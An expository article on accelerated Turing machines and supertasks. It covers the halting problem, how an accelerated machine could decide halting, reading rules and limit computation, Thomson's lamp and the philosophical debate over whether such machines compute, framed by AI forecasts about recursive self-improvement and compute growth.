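# Accelerated Turing machines and reasoning about unlimited computing power in AI

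## Turing machines, halting, and the difference between steps and seconds

An accelerated Turing machine is an imaginary computer that performs each step in half the time of the step before. Its first step takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, so infinitely many steps fit into one second. It is also called an accelerating Turing machine or a Zeno machine, after Zeno of Elea, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve dividing a journey into endlessly many parts. Logicians use the idea to ask what a computer could work out if time were no obstacle, and philosophers use it to ask whether anything could finish a supertask, an infinite series of acts.

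The same arithmetic now appears in AI forecasts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies AI systems that help build their successors. Ord points out that if each round of improvement took half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite time. How much we can conclude from this result depends on several distinctions, most of which already apply to ordinary, non-accelerating Turing machines.

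### The machine and its rule table

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) started from a person calculating on paper and reduced the activity to its simplest parts. The paper becomes an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine has a head that scans one square at a time, and at any moment it is in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter.

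The adding machine in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* is a small example. Its tape represents each number n as a row of n + 1 ones, with a 0 between the two numbers to be added. Four states, here labelled A to D, are enough.

| State | If the head scans 0 | If the head scans 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (never happens) | write 0, move right, enter B |
| B | write 1, move right, enter C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
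| C | write 0, move right, enter D | write 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | (never happens) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts in state A at the left end of 11011. Bold type marks the scanned square.

| Step | State | Tape before the step | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | **1** 1 0 1 1 | erases the first 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 **1** 0 1 1 | passes over a 1 |
| 3 | B | 0 1 **0** 1 1 | fills the gap with a 1 |
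| 4 | C | 0 1 1 **1** 1 | turns back |
| 5 | C | 0 1 **1** 1 1 | continues left |
| 6 | C | 0 **1** 1 1 1 | continues left |
| 7 | C | **0** 1 1 1 1 | finds the left edge, turns right |
| 8 | D | 0 **1** 1 1 1 | erases a 1 and halts |

Three ones remain, which stand for the number 2. Turing's first example, by contrast, never stops. It prints a 0, moves along, prints a 1, moves along and begins again. He wanted machines that never stop because he was studying numbers whose digits go on forever.

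A problem is computable if some rule table makes the machine halt on every input, after finitely many steps, with the right answer on its tape. This definition sets no time limit, so a function counts as computable even if the calculation would take longer than the Sun will last. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article concludes that a function is never uncomputable for lack of time or memory. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. If they are right, no laptop or data centre can solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve.

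### The halting problem

The standard example of such a problem is the halting problem: to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the short proof that no program can decide halting. Suppose some program could. We could then use it to build a new program, q, which takes any program p and checks whether p halts when given its own text. If p would halt, q loops forever; if p would not halt, q halts at once. When q is run on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so the supposed program cannot exist.

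Hamkins and Nenu trace this argument to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, although textbooks usually credit it to Turing. They find the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing did prove that no machine can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. That problem and the halting problem translate readily into one another, so Hamkins and Nenu think it is fair to give him qualified credit.

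If a program halts, anyone can find this out by running it and waiting, because it will stop after finitely many steps. If it runs forever, waiting never settles the question, because even after a billion steps the watcher can't rule out that it will halt on the next one. Many mathematical questions depend on whether a program runs forever. For example, a program can test the whole numbers one by one against a conjecture and stop at the first counterexample. It runs forever exactly when the conjecture is true, so a method for deciding halting would settle every conjecture of this form. Watching alone could show that a program never halts only if someone saw the whole infinite run, which an accelerated machine would make possible by completing infinitely many steps in a finite time.

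### Finitely many steps, or a finite time

Neither the proof nor the definition it relies on involves speed. Turing specified what his machine can do in one move, but not how long a move takes. Copeland (2002), in *Accelerating Turing Machines*, observes that Emil Post, who described a nearly identical device the same year, didn't specify this either. Turing did include a clock when he wanted one, in his 1948 work on networks of simple switching units.

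Copeland draws a distinction that many writers overlook, between requiring a procedure to finish in a finite number of steps and requiring it to finish in a finite amount of time. If every step lasts at least a nanosecond, the two requirements are equivalent, because infinitely many steps would take forever. Without some such minimum, a procedure might complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, although a procedure with finitely many steps still ends in finite time if each step does.

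Whether it can do so is a matter of adding up the step times. For the accelerated machine these are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Write S for the sum of the first n of them:

S = 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ

Doubling every term gives

2S = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

The second line is the same as the first, except that it has an extra 1 and lacks the final term 1/2ⁿ. Subtracting the first line from the second therefore leaves S = 1 − 1/2ⁿ. After ten steps the machine has used 1023/1024 of its second, and after twenty, less than a millionth of a second remains. The running total never passes 1, but it gets as close to 1 as we like, which is what mathematicians mean when they say that the infinite series adds up to 1. There is no last step, and every step, including the trillionth, finishes before the second ends. Shrinking steps alone would not guarantee this, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + … grows without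 limit.

The pattern is older than Turing's paper. Copeland traces it to a lecture Bertrand Russell gave in Boston in 1914, and also finds it in work by Ralph Blake in 1926 and Hermann Weyl in 1927. Weyl imagined a machine that would run through all the natural numbers on this timetable and so determine whether a number of any given kind exists. Russell later conceded that a man could not recite all the digits of π in this way, but he called this "medically impossible", not logically impossible.

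### Four things people mean by ever more computing power

Phrases such as "ever more computing power" or "unlimited speed" can refer to four quite different situations.

The mildest case is a computer that is faster by a fixed factor. If it is a million times faster than another machine, it does twelve days of the slower machine's work in about a second. It halts on exactly the same programs as the slower machine and runs forever on the rest.

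Endless exponential growth is a much stronger assumption, and current trends make it tempting. Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry, finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. (In 2023 it grew nearly six times a year.) If a single computer's speed doubled on that schedule for ever, it would double 120 times in ninety years, making the computer about 10³⁶ times faster than today. But then and at every later date, its speed and the total number of steps it had taken would still be finite, so running a program on it would never show that the program runs for ever.

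Growth can also become infinite at a finite date. A quantity that equals 1/(1 − t) at time t is 10 when t is 0.9, 1,000 when t is 0.999, and undefined when t is 1. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that people writing about AI now use the word for rapid take-off in general, including kinds of growth that never reach infinity. Even for models that do contain a true singularity, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. They expect it to follow the curve for a while and then depart from it.

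The last case is a machine that has completed infinitely many steps. Reaching infinite speed at a finite time is not enough for this. Suppose a computer runs at 1,000,000/√(1 − t) steps per second, where t is the time in seconds. Its speed exceeds every limit as t approaches one second, but it completes only two million steps by then because it spends so little time at the highest speeds. An accelerated Turing machine does complete infinitely many steps by the end of the second, since for every n it has finished n steps by time 1 − 1/2ⁿ. For its work to be useful, however, the machine must also be in a definite condition when the second is up, with an answer that somebody can read. The rule table does not determine that condition, because it specifies only what follows each individual step.

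### Serial speed and total computing power

In all four cases, "speed" could mean either serial speed or total computing power. Serial speed is the number of steps a computer can take per second when each step depends on the one before. Total computing power is the number of operations per second across all processors, whether or not those operations are related. A thousand processors that each perform a billion operations per second have a total computing power of a trillion operations per second. They can finish a trillion unrelated sums in one second, but if each of a trillion steps needs the result of the last, they take about seventeen minutes, the same as a single processor.

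*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between total computation and computation that must be done in sequence. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the batch. Liu and colleagues assume, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems are inherently serial. They also acknowledge that many individual cases of these problems have parallel shortcuts, and that an approximate answer is often good enough.

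An accelerated Turing machine has one head and one tape, so everything it gains is serial speed. Most published figures on the growth of AI computing don't measure this. Epoch AI reports that the record capacity of an AI data centre, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is total computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the product of 11.25 down to a factor of ten a year. Investment adds more computing power than better hardware does, and it mostly buys more chips of the same speed. Chips have also become more parallel. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that the industry turned to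 several processors per chip because they use power more efficiently than a single faster one. A tenfold rise in effective compute may therefore do little to speed up a task whose steps must run one after another.

### Why forecasters consider extreme speed

*Unbounded analysis*, an article on method in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), gives one reason for AI researchers to study machines so far from any real computer. Its central example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end. No computer could run it, but it showed that a machine could play perfect chess in principle, contrary to Poe's argument, and that the obstacle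 was speed.

The same test applies to other obstacles. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would bind even a superintelligent system, and several are unrelated to processor speed. If nobody can simulate an organism or an economy accurately, an experiment on it takes as long as the organism or economy takes to respond. No finite speed, however great, would solve the halting problem, because that would require completing infinitely many steps. Forecasters should account for both kinds of obstacle no matter how much hardware they assume.

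Where extreme speed would remove an obstacle, the forecaster still has to ask how much speed is enough and whether anything else could remove it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. It won partly because machines had become faster, and partly because programmers had found ways to skip most of the search Shannon described.

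## How an accelerated Turing machine works and what it can decide

In *A note on accelerated Turing machines*, Calude and Staiger (2010) have step n take 1/2ⁿ of a second, as above, and assume the steps are otherwise alike. Copeland has the first step take one "moment", so the run fits into two moments. The choice doesn't affect the results, and the times below follow the one-second version.

### The timetable

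In a 1914 lecture, Russell applied the halving pattern only to a runner on a race-course, but in 1936 he applied it to a man whose skill doubles with every operation. Weyl made a conditional claim, which Svozil quotes at length in *The Church-Turing thesis as a guiding principle for physics*. Weyl thought nobody can complete the infinite, but he argued that anyone who lets Achilles cross infinitely many sub-distances has no reason to deny that a machine could make infinitely many decisions. Ian Stewart applied the halving pattern to Turing machines in *Nature* in 1991, and Copeland developed the idea in several papers from 1998 on.

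The table compares an accelerated machine with an ordinary processor that performs a billion steps per second.

| Steps completed by the accelerated machine | Seconds elapsed | Seconds left | Steps completed by the ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 750,000,000 |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.03125 | 968,750,000 |
| 10 | 0.99902 | 0.00098 | 999,023,437 |
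| 20 | 0.99999905 | 0.00000095 | 999,999,046 |
| 30 | 0.9999999991 | 0.0000000009 | 999,999,999 |

Each step takes half of the time that is left, so nearly all the steps happen at the very end. At 0.999 seconds the machine has completed nine steps and is about to finish its tenth. The eight-step addition of 1 and 1 described earlier would take it 255/256 of a second, whereas the ordinary processor needs eight billionths. The accelerated machine takes the lead only with its billionth step, when the fraction of a second left has about 300 million zeros after the decimal point. Physics may well rule out steps that short, but the definition doesn't require the machine to be physically possible. Acceleration therefore helps only with calculations that would take the processor more than a second, and most of all with those that never end.

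### Deciding whether a program halts

Suppose we want to know whether a program T halts on an input w. Calude and Staiger give the accelerated machine a short procedure:

1. Write 0 on the output square.
2. Set a counter i to 1.
3. Simulate the first i steps of T on w.
4. If T has halted within those steps, write 1 on the output square.
5. Add 1 to i and go back to line 3.

When the second is up, somebody reads the output square.

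Line 1 writes a 0, the provisional answer that T does not halt. Line 3 restarts the simulation on every pass, covering one step of T on the first pass, two on the second and so on. Reaching T's thousandth step this way takes 500,500 simulated steps, but any finite number of steps fits within the one second. If T halts at its kth step, pass k detects this after some finite number N of the machine's own steps. At most 1 − 1/2ᴺ seconds have then passed, so there is still time for line 4 to change the 0 to a 1. Later passes only write 1 over 1. If T runs forever, the condition in line 4 never holds and the 0 stays. At one second, the recorded digit is therefore 1 if T halts and 0 if it never does.

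*Super Turing-Machines* describes a version without the restarts. The machine runs the tested program straight through, and if the program ends, the head returns to the first square and replaces the 0 there. Another version in Copeland's work has a hooter instead of the output square. A hoot means that the program has halted, and silence until the end means that it runs forever. This version makes clear that the machine does not announce a "no", so the person with the clock has to infer it.

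This is also why the procedure does not contradict Turing's result. The halting theorem rules out a machine that produces the right answer and then halts. When T runs forever, the accelerated machine never halts either, and its 0 counts as an answer only because somebody reads it at the agreed time. (Philosophers dispute whether the square must show anything definite at that moment, and whether a machine read in this way is still a Turing machine.)

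A machine of the same design can determine whether any endless mechanical search ever succeeds. One of Copeland's examples is whether the decimal expansion of π contains n sevens in a row, for any chosen n. Another is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, named in the title of Turing's 1936 paper, which is the problem of deciding which formulas of the predicate calculus, the standard logic of "all" and "some", are theorems. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this. However, a program can derive theorems one after another so that each one eventually appears. An accelerated machine could compare every theorem with the formula in question and write 1 if it found a match.

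### Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test these numbers in order, subtracting each smaller prime in turn until the result is also prime. For 12, it subtracts 2 to get 10, then 3 to get 9, then 5 to get 7, which is prime, so it moves on to 14. Each test ends because only finitely many primes are smaller than the number being tested. The program halts only if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes.

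At ordinary speed, this program could never confirm the conjecture, and refuting it might take impractically long. If the smallest counterexample had a hundred digits, a computer that tested a billion even numbers per second would need more than 10⁸⁹ seconds to find it. An accelerated machine would reach that number, or any other finite number, before the second ended. If there is no counterexample, it would test every even number and the output square would still hold 0 at the end of the second, so a 0 would mean that the conjecture is true.

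A millionth of a second before the end, the machine has completed 19 steps and has barely started checking the number 4. Someone who stopped it then would learn almost nothing. The final 0 would not come with a proof, since it would show only that an exhaustive search found no exception.

Strictly speaking, a single question like this one needs no special machine, because one of two trivial programs, "print true" and "print false", gives the right answer, though we may not know which. The accelerated machine adds one method that works for every conjecture of this form.

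### Questions about machines of the same kind

Svozil argues that an accelerated machine leads to the same contradiction as an ordinary program that decides halting. If an accelerated machine could decide halting for every program, including programs that call on accelerated machines, we could use it to build the program from the proof of the halting theorem. This program, A, halts on a program B exactly when B runs forever on its own text. Given its own text, A would then halt exactly when it runs forever, which is a contradiction. Svozil concludes that models of computation this powerful are inconsistent, at least if they work with ordinary bits.

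Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, reply that there is no contradiction because nobody could build A. A would have to halt, after finitely many steps, exactly when B runs forever. But an accelerated machine establishes that B runs forever only by going through infinitely many steps without B halting, and it then has no steps left in which to halt.

According to Ord and Kieu, accelerated machines can determine whether other accelerated machines halt. If halting means being finished by the outside clock, the answer is always yes, because every run is over after one second. If it means stopping after finitely many steps, an accelerated machine halts exactly when the ordinary machine with the same rule table does, and the procedure above decides that. However, Calude and Staiger cite Svozil as having proved that accelerated machines cannot decide whether accelerated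 machines halt. The two positions are compatible if Svozil uses "decide" to mean producing an answer that the machine can go on to use, which is what A requires.

Accelerated machines still cannot solve some problems, including one close to the halting problem. Ord and Kieu allow the machine to mark its output square only once. Such a machine cannot write 1 for every program that runs forever and leave the square unmarked for every program that halts. If it could, each 1 would appear after finitely many steps, so an ordinary machine with the same rule table would write the same 1, only later. We could run that ordinary machine alongside the program under test until either the program halted or a 1 appeared. One of the two would have to happen, so an ordinary machine could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

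In *Hypercomputation* (2002), Ord generalises the point by showing that accelerated machines with a mark-once output square decide exactly the computably enumerable sets. These are the sets for which an ordinary program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The set of programs that halt is computably enumerable, but the set of programs that run forever is not. An accelerated machine can therefore compute the halting function, and it can swap 0 and 1, but it cannot compute the halting function and then swap the 0 and 1 in the result. A person who reads the square afterwards can make the swap, but the machine can't because the second in which it runs is already over.

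Ord calls this very unusual for a serious model of computation, and doubts that the physical limit on computation lies there, since engineers can normally feed the output of one device into another. Copeland's remedy is to attach accelerated machines to an ordinary computer, which starts a new one whenever it has to determine whether some program halts, waits for the result and carries on. Because the combined device can use these results, Turing's argument applies to it again, as Ord and Kieu point out, and it cannot solve its own halting problem.

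### Why the machine needs infinite memory

The counter in the halting procedure grows without limit, so on an endless run the machine uses infinitely many squares of tape. A program that repeatedly sets i to 1 also runs forever, but it uses very little tape. Calude and Staiger proved that a machine gains nothing from acceleration if it uses only a finite amount of tape on each input.

Their proof counts a machine's possible configurations. A configuration consists of the machine's state, its head position and the contents of its tape. If a run uses only finitely many squares, only finitely many configurations are possible. With four states, ten squares and two symbols, for example, there are 4 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 40,960. A run with more steps than possible configurations must repeat a configuration. Since the rule table determines what follows each configuration, the machine then repeats the same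 cycle forever, and nothing new will appear on the output square.

An ordinary machine can therefore do the accelerated machine's work. It simulates the run at normal speed and records every configuration. If the run halts, the machine reports that it halted. If a configuration repeats, the machine reports that the run never halts. As long as the run uses finite memory, one of these must happen after finitely many steps. The ordinary machine does not need to know in advance how much memory the run will use.

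The theorem does not require a single memory limit for all inputs. A machine may use a hundred squares on one input and a trillion on another, and acceleration still adds nothing to what it can decide as long as each amount is finite. To decide something an ordinary machine cannot, an accelerated machine must use infinite memory, and *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?* (2009) adds that it must do so on infinitely many inputs. If there were only finitely many such inputs, an ordinary machine could look up their answers in a stored table and compute the rest.

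Ord suggests that the need for infinite memory may be weaker than it looks. If the tested program halts, the accelerated machine detects this after using a finite amount of tape. If the program runs forever, the 0 is correct from the start. So for every input, some finite amount of tape is enough to give the correct answer. But no program can compute a sufficient amount for every input. If one could, an ordinary machine could decide halting by running the tested program until it halted, repeated an earlier configuration or exceeded that amount of tape.

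The theorem also applies to computers with a fixed memory. A computer with a gigabyte of memory and no other storage has about 2 to the power of eight billion configurations, so an ordinary Turing machine with enough tape could in principle decide whether any given program on it halts. Accelerating such a computer infinitely would save an immense amount of time, but it would not settle any uncomputable question.

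### Programs that guess and revise

Even at normal speed, an ordinary computer can come close to solving the halting problem. It can display "runs forever" while it simulates a program, and change the display to "halts" if the program stops. For every program, the display is correct from some finite moment on, but while it shows "runs forever", the user cannot tell whether it is correct yet.

In *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski* (1965), Hilary Putnam studied procedures of this type, allowing them to change their answer any finite number of times. Answers that a program can reach in this way are called limit-computable. The halting display changes at most once, but other problems need more changes. To count the programs on a list that eventually halt, a computer can start with a guess of 0 and add 1 whenever one stops. For a list of a thousand programs,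 the guess may change up to a thousand times. *Discrete Transfinite Computation* (2014) identifies the uncertainty about further changes as the feature that takes these procedures beyond the computable.

A result known as Shoenfield's Limit Lemma, which *On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs* (2015) restates, shows how far they reach. A problem is limit-computable exactly when an ordinary computer could solve it if somebody supplied correct answers to its questions about halting. The proof has two halves:

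- Suppose a computer can solve the problem with the help of such answers. Replace each answer with a guess, obtained by running the program in question for s steps, and repeat the whole calculation with larger and larger s. The original calculation asked only finitely many questions, so from some s onward all the guesses are right, and so is the result.
- Suppose instead that a program's guesses eventually settle. For each stage s, ask whether the guess ever changes after s. This is a halting question, because a program can search for the next change and stop if it finds one. Go through the stages until the answer is no, and the guess at that stage is final.

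Copeland's combined device, an ordinary computer with a supply of accelerated machines, correctly answers questions about halting. By the lemma, it can solve exactly the limit-computable problems. An ordinary computer also displays the right answers to all of these after a finite time, but the accelerated machines let the user know that an answer is final.

### How the reading rule changes what the machine can decide

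A single accelerated machine would also decide every limit-computable problem if it could change its output square any finite number of times. The answer would be the symbol on which the square settled. Potgieter, in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, uses twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) to show what goes wrong when the square does not settle. A program works through the numbers in blocks of a hundred, writes 0 in the square at the start of each block and changes it to 1 if the block contains a pair. The square settles on 0 if there are finitely many pairs, but if there are infinitely many, it keeps changing and has no final symbol.

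Machines under this rule have a halting problem of their own, in which "halting" means that the output settles. Suppose a machine Y could always determine whether another machine's output settles. We could then build a machine X that runs Y on whatever description it receives. X flips its own output square at every step while Y's output square shows 1, for "settles", and leaves it unchanged while Y's shows 0. When X is given its own description, it flips its square forever if Y settles on 1, and its output settles if Y settles on 0, so Y is wrong in either case. Ord and Kieu's way of avoiding this contradiction does not work here, because Y's final answer is in place after finitely many steps and X has infinitely many left in which to act on it.

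Calude and Staiger read the answer from the machine's states instead of the output square, using either the set of states that occurred at all or the set that occurred infinitely often. They describe the result using two standard classes of problem. Σ₁ contains questions of the form "is there a number n such that…?", where a program can check the condition for each n. Σ₂ contains questions of the form "is there a number m such that for every n…?". Whether there are only finitely many twin primes is a Σ₂ question, since it asks whether there is a number m above which no pair lies. The table lists the rules from weakest to strongest.

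| What the reader looks at | Problems decided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A square that the machine may mark once (Ord) | Σ₁, the computably enumerable sets | Does this program halt? |
| The states that occurred at all (Calude and Staiger) | Σ₁ problems joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Does program A halt while program B runs forever? |
| The final symbol on a square that always settles (Potgieter) | The limit-computable problems | Do an even number of the programs on this list halt? |
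| The states that occurred infinitely often (Calude and Staiger) | Σ₂ problems joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Does this search succeed infinitely often? |

With the strongest rule, a machine could settle the twin prime question by entering a special state whenever it found a new pair. Reading the result then takes much more than checking one square, so Calude and Staiger add two machines to do it. One records, for every step, which states occur after it, and the other works out the limit of that infinite record. Some of the extra power therefore comes from reading the result, not from the accelerated machine.

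### Machines that continue after infinitely many steps

An accelerated machine stops being useful at the moment its answer is ready. Hamkins, in *Infinite time Turing machines*, describes a machine that keeps computing after that point. Jeff Kidder defined it in 1989, and he and Hamkins worked out the early theory as graduate students at Berkeley. Its stages are numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by ω, the first infinite stage, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. If the first infinite batch of steps took one second, the next half a second and so on, infinitely many batches would fit into two seconds.

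The rule table doesn't determine what happens at stage ω, because no single step leads there. Hamkins therefore adds a rule for ω and every later stage that has no immediate predecessor. The head returns to the left end of the tape, and the machine enters a special "limit" state. Each square holds the symbol it had settled on, or 1 if it had kept changing. The machine then follows the rule table again.

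With this addition the machine can give a "no" by itself. It simulates the program, and if the program halts, the machine writes 1 and stops. If the machine reaches the limit state, the program has not halted at any finite step, so the rule table can make the machine write 0 and stop, or use the answer in a further calculation. The machine can also decide whether there are infinitely many twin primes. It keeps a spare square at 0 and switches it to 1 and back whenever it finds a pair. At stage ω the square shows 1 if there are infinitely many pairs and 0 if there are not.

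The machine can settle every statement of first-order arithmetic by repeating such searches. These are the statements we can express with addition, multiplication, logical connectives, and "all" and "some" applied to whole numbers. Each statement requires only finitely many limit stages. The machine can therefore decide problems outside every class in the table, and Hamkins shows that it can also decide some problems about infinite sets of numbers. It cannot decide whether machines of its own kind halt, because these machines can act on their answers and so Turing's argument still applies.

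If an ordinary machine repeats a configuration, it will never halt, and Calude and Staiger's theorem depends on this. The same inference fails for infinite-time machines. Hamkins gives the example of one that does nothing until it enters the limit state, and then halts. It repeats its opening configuration infinitely many times before halting at stage ω.

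## Whether the machine is coherent and still a Turing machine

The halting procedure ends when somebody reads the output square at the one-second mark. This assumes that an endless series of steps can be completed, and that the square then shows whatever the machine left on it. Philosophers debated both assumptions in the 1950s, using the example of a lamp rather than a computer.

### Thomson's lamp

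James Thomson (1954), in *Tasks and Super-Tasks*, introduced the term "super-task" and argued that nobody could perform one. His example is a reading lamp with a single button, which turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp starts off. Somebody presses the button after one minute, again half a minute later, again a quarter of a minute after that, and so on, so that infinitely many presses fit into two minutes. Thomson's argument runs as follows:

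1. Somebody presses the button infinitely many times within two minutes, and each press changes the lamp's state.
2. At two minutes, the lamp is either on or off.
3. It is not on, because the person never turned it on without turning it off again.
4. It is not off, because the person did turn it on, and after that never turned it off without turning it on again.

Lines 2, 3 and 4 cannot all be true, so Thomson rejected line 1.

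Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that lines 3 and 4 do not follow. Every press happens before two minutes, so the instructions fix the lamp's state at every moment before then, but not at two minutes. They imply that whenever the lamp is on before two minutes, it will be off at some later moment before two minutes, and the other way round. This is consistent with the lamp being either on or off at two minutes.

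The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) describes two such lamps devised by John Earman and John Norton. A metal ball bounces on a metal plate, staying in the air for one minute, then half a minute, then a quarter, and so on until it comes to rest. In one version, contact completes a circuit, so the lamp comes on at each bounce and stays on once the ball lies still. In the other, contact breaks the circuit, so the lamp ends up off. Both lamps switch infinitely often in two minutes, and the ball's resting on the plate determines the final state of each.

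In 1970 Thomson called his own argument "worthless" and doubted that any simple argument could show a completed supertask to be self-contradictory. He still held that anyone who proposes a machine that completes one must explain what condition the machine is in afterwards, and Copeland agrees.

In *Super-Tasks, Accelerating Turing Machines and Uncomputability*, Shagrir (2004) follows Earman and Norton in explaining why the argument seemed so convincing. It relies on an unstated assumption of persistence, that the lamp stays as the last press left it. Since there is no last press here, persistence amounts to requiring that the final state be the limit of the earlier ones, and the sequence off, on, off, on has no limit. (If off counts as 0 and on as 1, the running average approaches ½, but as Thomson remarked, that doesn't determine whether the lamp is on.) The contradiction therefore needs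 persistence as well as infinitely many presses. The University of Pittsburgh course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox* similarly conclude that whenever a supertask leads to a contradiction, it seems possible to trace the contradiction to some added assumption.

A puzzle that John Littlewood published in 1953 shows that persistence can also be ambiguous. A person puts balls 1 to 10 into a jar and takes out ball 1, then puts in balls 11 to 20 and takes out ball 2, and so on, ever faster. If each ball stays where the person last put it, the jar is empty at the end, because the person took out every ball at some point. If the final number of balls continues the trend of 9, 18, 27, the jar holds infinitely many. We have to give up one of these assumptions. The halting procedure avoids this ambiguity because its answer depends on a single square, which changes at most once.

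McLaughlin (1998) dissents in *Thompson's lamp is dysfunctional*, deriving a contradiction from the lamp using internal set theory, a framework that allows infinitely small numbers. McLaughlin concludes that space and time would appear grainy at some scale. But internal set theory proves nothing new about ordinary numbers and sets, so the contradiction probably comes from how McLaughlin translates the lamp into it.

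### A machine that prints every digit of π

Thomson used the same reasoning against a machine that writes down all the digits of π in finite time. If that machine is possible, he argued, we could connect it to another that shows on a dial whether the latest digit is odd or even, and at the end no reading on the dial would be correct. Copeland replies that only the combination is impossible. A device that keeps a wire at a high voltage and a device that keeps it at a low voltage are each possible, even though they cannot both succeed on the same wire at once.

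Charles Chihara raised a different objection in 1965. His machine prints the digits of π along a tape and then shuts itself off. We should then be able to see from the tape which digit it printed last, but π has no last digit. The objection depends on an ambiguity in the word "complete", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in connection with Zeno's runner. Completing a task can mean performing its final act or performing every act in it. The two are equivalent for finite tasks, but a machine could print every digit of π without ever printing a final one. Copeland therefore considers Chihara's description inconsistent, since it requires both an endless series of printings and a last one.

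Copeland grants that no Turing machine could print all of π and then halt. If it obeyed an instruction to halt, we could trace its steps backwards from the halt, and we would never reach a step that printed a digit, because that digit would be the last digit of π, and π has no last digit. Something else has to stop the machine, such as a clock that cuts off its power when the time is up.

The final state of the tape depends on details that Chihara left open. Suppose the machine prints every digit on the same square, erasing the previous digit each time. If symbols can appear and disappear only when the machine prints and erases, no such machine is possible. The square could not end up with a digit on it, because the machine erases every digit it prints, or end up blank, because the machine prints a new digit after every erasure. If each symbol instead fades by itself shortly after the machine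 prints it, the description is consistent, but the square ends up blank and keeps no record of the work.

In Copeland's preferred version, the machine lays down fresh tape as it goes and writes each digit of π on a new square. When the time is up, the user holds one end of an endless tape with every digit on it. Copeland says the scanner is then "Nowhere", because it has moved past every point on its path. The digits persist, since each one stays where the machine wrote it.

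### An answer that somebody reads at a stated time

If these replies succeed, a machine can complete infinitely many steps without contradiction. The halting procedure does not contradict the halting theorem either, because its output of 0 counts as an answer only if someone reads it at the agreed time.

Copeland makes this precise by distinguishing two senses of computing. A machine computes a value *internally* if it produces the value and then halts, and we can tell from the machine alone that it has halted. Halting can mean stopping altogether, sounding a hooter or writing an agreed string of digits. A machine computes a value *externally* if it displays the value at an agreed place and at an agreed time after receiving the input. It need not halt, but whoever reads it needs a clock. Some electronic circuits show the correct output a fixed number of clock ticks after receiving the input,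 and the signal before and after that moment may be useless.

The halting theorem concerns only internal computation. Its proof changes what a program does at the step where it gives its answer. This change can't be made to the accelerated machine, because it has no step at which a 0 becomes final.

The agreed time has to be limited. Copeland and Shagrir (2011), in *Do Accelerating Turing Machines Compute the Uncomputable?*, point out that if it could be all of time, an ordinary computer that guesses and revises its guess would also compute the halting function externally. With acceleration, the answer can be read after one second.

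Copeland's combined device, an ordinary computer with a supply of accelerated machines, computes the halting function internally, but it is not a Turing machine. Copeland considers whether the proof of the halting theorem also rules out this device. The program that produces the contradiction in that proof now runs on the combined device and checks whether the Turing machine with the program's own number halts. No Turing machine has that number, so the answer is no, and the program halts without contradiction.

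### Whether the Turing machine does the computing

Shagrir argues that no accelerated Turing machine computes the halting function, though he doesn't dispute Copeland's distinction. He applies Benacerraf's reply to the output square. No single step leads to the one-second mark, so the rule table doesn't determine what the square contains at that moment. The square could show 0, 1, 17 or nothing, and each would be consistent with everything the machine had done.

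According to Shagrir, people expect the right digit because they switch to thinking about a physical device. Such a device still exists at one second, and its square keeps its symbol until something changes it. If anything computes the halting function, it is this device. The Turing machine computes only what its slower counterpart does, returning 1 if the tested program halts and otherwise never returning a value.

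The infinite-time machines that Hamkins studies compute the halting function. Shagrir accepts this, but attributes their extra power to the added rule for infinite stages, not to completing infinitely many steps.

So far, Copeland and Shagrir differ mainly over words. Given a device whose square showed the right digit at one second for every program, they could agree about everything it did and still disagree about whether to call what computed the answer a Turing machine. But Shagrir's argument also implies that shrinking the device's steps does not guarantee an answer, because the square must survive the run and keep its symbol.

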